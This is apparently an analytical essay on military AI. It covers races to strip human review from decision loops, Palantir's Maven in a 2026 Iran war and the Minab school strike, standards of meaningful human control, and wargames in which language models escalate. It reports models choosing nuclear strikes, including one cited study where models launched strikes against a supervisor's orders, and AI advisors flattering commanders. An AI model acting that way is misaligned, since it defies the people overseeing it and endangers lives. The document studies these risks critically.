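John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, took the simplified loop to its extreme in their article "On Hyperwar". In it, swarms of autonomous weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017).

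Husain and Allen describe hyperwar as combat in which automation removes most human decisions. People provide "broad, high-level inputs", and machines plan, carry out and adapt the operation, making thousands of decisions without further human direction. Its two distinguishing features are speed and concurrency (many actions happening at once). Concurrency is the harder problem for a human supervisor. If a thousand decisions arrive together, one person spending a minute on each would need almost seventeen hours to review them.

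Delegating to machines resembles Boyd's advice to state an intent and trust subordinates with the rest. But the machines have not shared the commander's experiences, so nobody can assume they will interpret a broad instruction as an officer from the same army would.

In *AI Will Change War*, a talk summarised by the US National Defense University, Allen and Husain (2021) argued that the time needed to complete the decision loop would fall to nearly zero. Allen wanted the United States to adopt AI early because its adversaries were already investing in it, and a country that lagged would decide more slowly and be easier to surprise. Their evidence was mostly imagined scenarios, some built by Husain's company. Such scenarios can show what war at machine speed might look like, but they assume that the faster side's machines are right about the situation.

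### Chinese writing on the limits of the human brain

Some officers and scholars in China reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", after which human thought could no longer keep up with the pace of combat.

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) examines 52 articles that Chinese party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. A few writers predicted that machines would replace human commanders. One described a battlefield that "the human brain can no longer quickly accommodate and efficiently process", and another expected people and machines to swap roles, with people supporting the machines' decisions. Most wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level,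 where leaders decide when to start and stop fighting. Some cited the Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argued that machines lack ingenuity, or that war is an attempt to influence human beings. One warned that total autonomy for machines would be a disaster for humanity.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the PLA's newspaper has promised for years that final authority will stay with the human commander, but doubts that the PLA can still keep this promise. According to the South China Morning Post, the newspaper has also warned that AI systems trained on human feedback could flatter commanders by confirming what they had already decided and ignoring the alternatives. Articles in official newspapers do not necessarily reveal policy, and a promise made in peacetime may not hold in a fast war.

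Even a commander who keeps final authority can lose control of the agenda. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information a commander sees and which courses of action look feasible in the time available. Watson describes human agency as "conditioned" rather than displaced.

### How both sides end up checking less

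The table shows a hypothetical race between two countries. Each country's AI advisor takes five minutes to assess a threat. People then check its sources (30 minutes), review the legal position (15 minutes) and deliberate (10 minutes), so a full cycle takes an hour. Whenever one country falls behind, it removes enough human steps to get ahead or, if it can't, to catch up.

| Move | Country A's cycle | Country B's cycle | Human steps left in A | Human steps left in B |
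|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 min | 60 min | 3 | 3 |
| A stops checking sources | 30 min | 60 min | 2 | 3 |
| B stops checking sources and legality | 30 min | 15 min | 2 | 1 |
| A drops its last two steps | 5 min | 15 min | 0 | 1 |
| B drops its last step | 5 min | 5 min | 0 | 0 |

Both countries end up deciding twelve times as fast as they did at the start, but neither is ahead, and both are more likely to act on a mistake. Suppose the AI is wrong in 8 percent of its assessments and each of the three human steps catches half of the errors that reach it. With all three steps in place, 1 percent of the assessments a country acts on are wrong. If the two advisors make their mistakes independently, removing the steps in both countries raises the chance that at least one of them acts on a false assessment from about 2 percent to about 15 percent.

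Whether such a race starts depends on what speed is worth. Let *g* be what a country gains by being faster than its rival, and also what it loses by being slower. Let *c* be the expected cost to that country of the extra mistakes it will make without a human step. Removing the step pays, whatever the rival does, when

g > c

The countries are then in the same prisoner's dilemma as Critch's boards, because once both are equally fast, each has lost *c* and gained nothing. Each country's mistakes may also harm the other by an amount *d*, for example when a false alarm leads to an attack. Each then loses *c* + *d*, although neither counted *d* when choosing. But if *c* is larger than *g*, a country does better to keep its human step even if its rival drops its own, so the race never begins.

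American policy now comes close to assuming that *g* is always larger. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told commanders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. It calls for AI agents to assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It also calls for monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI and complete their operational cycles.

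The strategy mostly seeks speed in adopting AI. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. The strategy does not tell commanders to stop approving strikes. But testing before deployment is also a human check, and testers have more time to look for faults than an officer in battle does. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the barriers that his department now treats as "operational risks".

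In April 2026, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli war on Iran as a reason for the PLA to adopt AI faster, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. This is evidence of a race to acquire AI, but there is much less evidence that either China or the United States has removed people from important decisions because the other did. Still, the fear that a rival will remove people may be enough to make a country do so itself, as Lohn observed of organisations in general.

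### Where a slow reviewer loses

The case for removing people is strongest when the threat moves at machine speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, makes this case with figures from computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If an AI system proposes a repair and a person needs two days to approve it, the average attacker will already have compromised the network, however careful the reviewer is.

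The same article harshly criticises reviewers who add nothing. There is little point in using a machine if a person repeats its work, and little protection if the person only glances at it. As a non-AI example, the article cites a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes on Pentagon systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. Such a review takes time and provides no safety. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the machine's task until a person can properly check it, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly. Repairing an isolated computer, which people can undo, would fall under looser rules than a lethal strike.

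Michael Raska, a military researcher in Singapore, makes a broader case for speed. In RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), he predicts that within two decades AI systems will run the whole loop almost instantly in some kinds of combat, such as intercepting hypersonic missiles. He adds that enemies could feed such systems false data and that it is unclear who is responsible for the systems' mistakes. His main present-day example is Ukraine, where AI picks out targets in drone footage in seconds, while people might need hours. Most of this advantage comes from faster observation, so a commander who gets the targets hours earlier can use some of the saved time to think.

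### From a loop to an arrow

Sam White of the US Army War College thinks armed forces are already going further. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes three stages. Software first merges observation and orientation into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then begins to anticipate what the enemy will do. Finally, it predicts a single outcome, attaches a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold a person set beforehand, which turns the loop into a one-way path from prediction to action. Ship defences such as Phalanx, which track incoming missiles and fire automatically, already work this way.

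White worries that these systems act on a prediction without understanding why the enemy is acting as it is. An enemy could feed them false signals to provoke a response, and two such systems could escalate a crisis before any leader knew it had begun. He proposes that commanders demand near-certainty in ambiguous crises and accept lower confidence when a ship is under fire.

One alarm threshold cannot serve both a ship in battle and a country in a tense peace, because attacks are much rarer in peacetime. Suppose a detector raises the alarm for 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. Near a ship in battle, where perhaps half of all fast-approaching objects are missiles, its alarms are right 99 percent of the time. In a tense peace, where perhaps one suspicious event in a thousand is the start of an attack, they are right only about 9 percent of the time. It would also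 be hard to confirm that a score of "near-certainty" was accurate, since that would take thousands of comparable cases, and there have never been thousands of crises between nuclear powers.

A reader's comment below White's article objects that his first stage does not speed up orientation and may bypass it. The commenter describes a confidence score as "calcified history", the product of training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years earlier. In Boyd's terms, the developers have done much of the orienting in advance, for a war they had to imagine. The officer who sets the threshold may know little about their assumptions.

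### Tactical speed and strategic choice

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022), a scholar of international politics, objects to the idea of automating the loop, arguing that AI makes human judgment more necessary in war. Automation works well when information is good and the required judgments are predictable, but in war information is poor and opponents react to what one does, so past patterns may mislead. People also have to supply intentions, legal limits and moral leadership.

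Some of this argument is out of date, because AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2022, and the Cipher Brief article notes that the mistakes a human reviewer can catch are becoming rarer. Johnson's point about opponents has held up better, because an enemy who knows how a system predicts can exploit it, even if it was accurate before. But even if he is right that judgment is becoming more valuable, commanders may not have time to use it.

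Doubts about the value of speed weaken the argument for the delegation trap more when the decision is strategic. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an article for a NATO air power centre, questions whether Boyd's OODA loop, a model made for two fighter pilots, fits a government. A strategy involves many people with loops of different lengths, and acting at the right moment may matter more than acting first. Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine speed sped up escalation, and machines responded worse than people might to the other side's signals that it wanted to de-escalate. Johnson reports that critics find Boyd's loop of little use in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies.

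In the twelve-hour case, the government's analysts need ten and a half hours to check the advisor's claims. Finishing in one hour would gain the government nothing, since the offer is worth the same at any time before the deadline. The government needs to decide within that window, but it doesn't need to decide before its rival. This changes if a third power is preparing a competing offer, because each would-be ally then has a reason to send its offer first. The less careful of the two then determines how much time both have.

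Johnson doubts that governments can automate tactics and keep people in charge of strategy, because a small clash can have large political consequences and a machine's prediction can gradually replace an officer's judgment. Elise Annett of the National Defense University wants commanders to be able to exercise human authority "at machine speed", but she also observes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that decision-making AI can leave less opportunity for political intervention. She would adjust how closely people are involved in individual decisions as the danger of escalation changes, and require direct human approval for commitments that are hard to reverse.

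White suggests something similar for automated systems, which would default to a defensive response or silent standby when uncertain. A navy could, for example, let a ship's computer shoot down an incoming missile but require ministers to approve any strike on its launch site. The ship would be just as safe from that missile, and the ministers would have time to find out whether the launch was an accident. The rule would be harder to keep once the captain believed a second missile was minutes away.

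## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the test of meaningful human control

In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US commanders used AI to help choose what to bomb and how. According to the Pentagon, people still made every decision to strike, so the campaign was far from hyperwar. But it tests how much control people have when they approve decisions that software has prepared. The usual standard is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, influence and answer for a decision, not merely approve it.

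### What Maven does before a commander approves a strike

The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts, and Palantir has since turned it into a decision support system that covers most of the targeting process. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes that process, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

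1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Users request lists of targets of a given type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and the software ranks them by strategic importance.
3. For a chosen target, Maven finds the friendly unit in the best position to strike and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
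4. A commander selects the target and the plan by clicking on a screen.
5. After the attack, the software reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to Stanley. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of Maven for its operational command.

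Maven differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision support systems can influence all four, though Blanchard and Bruun doubt that they do much yet to shape the goals. These systems cause harm indirectly. If one mistakes a civilian building for a barracks, the mistake does no harm unless a person accepts it and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

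American policymakers pay less attention to this kind of risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main rule on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. They think officials have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that a person who makes the final choice is still exercising their own judgment.

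### One target every 86 seconds

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. At 1,000 targets a day, the attackers would strike one every 86 seconds on average. The table shows how long each team could spend on a target if 10 or 50 teams (invented numbers) shared the work around the clock.

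| Period | Average interval | Time per target with 10 teams | Time per target with 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (1,000 targets) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| First 38 days (13,000 targets) | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Fourteen minutes is enough to read a file and look at a recent photograph, but probably not to find out whether the file is wrong. Giving every target on the first day one of the ninety-minute checks from the twelve-hour case would have taken 63 teams, so even 50 would have been too few.

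The first day may have been less rushed than these averages suggest, because much of the review happened earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Ten teams with 48 hours to review 1,000 targets could spend almost half an hour on each.

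### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 adults.

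American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found plenty of evidence to the contrary. By 2017, the school apparently had walls and entrances separating it from the neighbouring base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

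Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human rather than the result of new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who build target lists, and he argued that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

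In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Target-list work that had once taken hours took minutes, and the pace of the campaign left less time for extra confirmation.

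These accounts are largely compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and cannot correct the military's databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was part of Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. All of this could be true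 even if the person who approved the strike had no realistic chance of discovering the error.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that they reached Central Command in April, and that the investigators then needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

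Nobody outside the inquiry can therefore say whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list or passed along a target that planners would have struck anyway. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Nobody has disclosed how long the last reviewer spent on the file.

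It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. The database would have been just as wrong, but planners with fewer targets might have left this one out or examined it longer. Haste can cause similar disasters without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

### Two sets of criteria

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is an influential account that sets two conditions for such control.

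- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and can rightly be held responsible for the result.

Under these conditions, people can control a machine without operating it at every moment. Operating it doesn't give them control if its behavior doesn't reflect what matters to them or if nobody understands it.

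This account was developed for autonomous systems. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the standard to decision support. They adapt a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons, and ask that human decision-makers be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether the system's inferences are true;
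- form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

Meaningful human control is mainly intended to make the person a fail-safe who catches mistakes that the system cannot catch itself. Signing each order does not meet this standard if the signer has no time to find a mistake or expects to be punished for objecting.

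Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two reasons people lack time. Time is inherently scarce when the situation imposes the limit, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes. Even then, a faster detector gives leaders more time only if it saves more minutes than they need to check its alarm. Scarcity is induced when superiors make people work at the machine's pace.

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted in the Israeli magazine +972, automation raised one targeting unit's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and the unit's members felt that superiors judged them by how many they produced. A source who worked with Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about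 10 percent of cases. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked, and checking their sex would catch few of those mistakes.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in scepticism about AI. Citing a NATO research report on human control of AI by Draper and colleagues, they add that the software should present its output in a form people can interpret, without overloading them with irrelevant information. This matters for Maven because putting everything on one screen can either save a commander's attention or hide disagreements between sources.

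Blanchard and Bruun add that developers make some of the relevant decisions long before a mission, when they define the types of target a system will look for. They also warn that the same equipment can count as decision support in one mode but not in another. The operator of a Patriot air-defence battery decides whether to engage in manual mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires without waiting for the operator. An assurance that a system is only for decision support therefore means little unless we know how a particular unit uses it.

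### Minab under each criterion

The process that led to the strike failed the tracking condition. American forces had a clear reason not to attack a school, and military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as one. But the people who built the strike plan never learned that the site was a school. This is a failure regardless of what Maven did, because the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people, databases and software.

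Tracing is harder to judge while the inquiry is secret. A commander presumably approved the strike and may be legally answerable for it. But the condition also requires someone who understands the system, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, some users were mistaken about what Maven could do. Palantir says the government was responsible for the data, while those users expected the software to find problems in it. When expectations differ like this, each side can believe the other has checked the data.

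The people involved had ways to check whether the site was still military. Reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for computer analysis comparing old and new satellite images, though Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. CNN's sources said that the warnings were there. The reviewers therefore seem to have lacked time, attention or encouragement more than evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence on targets. It is not known whether the Minab reviewer had so little time, so nobody can yet say whether that person could form a considered judgment.

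Estimating the strike's effects would have required asking who was in the building. None of the military's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch. Their numbers across the department had fallen by roughly 90 percent in recent years, and Central Command's group had shrunk from ten people to one.

In principle, people could still filter the AI's advice by removing targets from the list. But a reviewer who believes the list is accurate has no reason to remove anything, so this power protects civilians only when the reviewer also has information from another source.

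The lack of time to check the target at Minab was mostly self-imposed. The United States chose when to attack, and the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. A school building does not move, so planners could have checked it weeks earlier. The strike is therefore weaker evidence for the delegation trap than it first appears. It shows that people can lose control while keeping formal authority, but not that a rival forced them to give up control. The delegation trap better describes the later campaign, when mobile launchers might escape within minutes.

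The military's response increased its reliance on the software. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes, and Maven now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. These functions may well save lives, but they also give users more reason to assume that Maven would have flagged any problem, which some users had assumed before it had these functions. The military has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets and added more public information about civilian activity, which should help reviewers who check the evidence themselves.

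### Advice about a rival's intentions

Some of the criteria for targeting apply as they stand to the secret offer in the twelve-hour case, but most need new wording.

| Criterion | Targeting | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The process responds to the laws of war and the commander's orders | Ministers state their aims before they see the advice, and can revise them |
| Tracing | A commander understands the system and answers for the strike | A minister answers for the decision and knows how little evidence there is of the advisor's skill at such questions |
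| Truth of inferences | Is this building military? | Would the same evidence appear if the advisor had misread the rival? |
| Considered judgment | Enough time to examine the target file | Enough time to hear a case against the advice |
| Likely effects | Blast radius and people nearby | Likely reactions, and which steps the government could take back |
| Filtering | Remove targets from the list | Reject the advice, or add options that it left out |

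Responsibility carries over most easily, because someone must answer for a decision about a treaty just as for one about a missile. Understanding the advisor is harder. An armed force that strikes 13,000 targets can measure how often its system errs, if it checks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". But a government may face a split between two rivals only once in a decade, which is too rare to measure how often its advisor errs.

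The requirement that the advice be true needs the most rewriting. Whether a building is a school doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but an intention may be secret, undecided, or likely to change as soon as the offer arrives. The government's analysts can confirm all of the advisor's factual claims and still misinterpret them. Suppose ministers initially think a lasting split is as likely as not, and the confirmed facts would appear in 90 percent of lasting splits but also in 45 percent of brief or staged quarrels. The probability of a lasting split is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or two in three. Checking the same claims again cannot reduce the remaining doubt, because the evidence fits both explanations. The analysts would do better to look for evidence that only a lasting split would produce.

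The deadline needs checking as well. If the advisor is the government's only source for the claim that the offer will be worthless after twelve hours, an error in that claim could create the time pressure that keeps anyone from discovering the error. In Amoroso and colleagues' terms, ministers would mistake an induced scarcity of time for an inherent one.

In 2026, American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation when officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the false report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials could catch the error through ordinary fact-checking because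 the claim was about cargo. If the chatbot had been wrong about why China sent the ship, they might have found nothing that settled the matter.

Filtering an AI's advice has to include the power to ask a different question from the one the AI was given. Maven can rank targets by importance, but Feldstein observes that such systems do not address whether striking more of them will win the war. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Commanders could have had full control of each strike and still pursued a strategy that did not work. For the head of government in the twelve-hour case, the equivalent mistake would be to examine the terms of the secret offer closely without asking whether to stay out of the quarrel.

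### Whether the standard is too vague or too costly

An officer could fairly complain that "considered" and "well-informed" are too vague to follow, since the criteria do not say whether 14 minutes is enough for a target or how sceptical a reviewer should be. Slow review is also risky, because a launcher that escapes in the meantime may later be used to kill soldiers or civilians. American officials value Maven because it lets them hit Iranian forces again before those forces can rebuild, and Cooper said in March that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

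The standard is vague, but so are others already in the laws of war. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target sets no minimum number of minutes either, and the UN mission still applied it to Minab. Armed forces can also turn the general standard into specific rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and have people review each target at every stage. An inspector could check whether a unit had done these things.

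The burden of human review depends on whether the target can move. Before the war, twenty teams working ten hours a day could review 1,000 fixed targets in five days, spending an hour on each. Reviews during the war would also be feasible. Spending 15 minutes on each of 13,000 targets at each of three stages (selection, execution and assessment afterwards) would take 9,750 team-hours over 38 days, or about eleven teams on duty at any time. The 15 minutes is an invented figure, and some targets would need far longer, but staffing does not look like the main obstacle.

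Speed matters more against moving targets, and advance checks are less useful. Commanders could set limits beforehand on where and what their forces may strike, and accept that some targets will escape. An army under surprise attack would have less room to do this than one that chose when to attack.

A different objection is that accuracy matters more than human control. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can be safer overall even though their accidents attract more attention. But he also notes that automation increases the number of strikes. For example, people who hit 200 targets with a 2 percent error rate make four mistakes, while an AI-assisted force that halves the error rate but hits 1,000 targets makes ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra 800 strikes were worth carrying out, which is a strategic judgment.

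When ministers take strategic advice from AI, exercising meaningful control can take so long that they miss the chance to act. The criteria for meaningful control do not remove this part of the delegation trap, but ministers can use them to see what they would give up by acting sooner.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump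 mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Bessent's version sets a low standard, which the United States met at Minab if Petraeus is right that a person made the final call there. China's wording could require more, but it does not define control. Neither version mentions how much time people should have, what independent information they need, or who is accountable for mistakes.

A written agreement could settle some of this, though compliance would be hard to verify. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but they expect little progress while relations between the great powers are poor. They suggest that states meanwhile put the criteria into their own military manuals. An officer who wanted another hour to check a target could then cite a rule.

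## Simulated crises and experiments on people who take AI advice

A leader who makes the final decision in a crisis may still hear an AI's recommendation before anyone else's. How dangerous that is depends on what AI systems tend to recommend and how readily people follow it. Researchers have studied both, mostly with games and surveys.

### The first wargames with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. The models could send messages, negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. The five models mostly chose peaceful actions, but all of them escalated at times, some started arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable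 pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China conflict. Models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. A model's aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked it to write out a discussion among the players or simply to state their decision. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly engaged with one another, and changing their backgrounds did not make them differ as real people would. A government that asked an AI advisor to simulate a debate in a rival's cabinet might get one with the same flaws.

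### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It picked the action from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

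At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 percent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

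| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the next turn. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats.

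Luck probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 won only in games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins would fall in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But Payne built each deadline into a particular scenario, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. That would require running the same crisis with and without a time limit. Until someone does, his advice to test models under different time frames is a sensible precaution, since an advisor's performance without time pressure may not predict its performance in an emergency.

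### Why other tests found less escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, a border crisis between two nuclear powers called Red and Blue, and expected to see nuclear war. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

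League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the text that models learn from, which they think contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson cannot settle which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves as well as in setting no goals. The answer matters to governments because officials can reword what they ask a model in minutes but cannot retrain it during a crisis.

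*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulations that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. Nuclear use was usually limited when it occurred.

The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear weapons, or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

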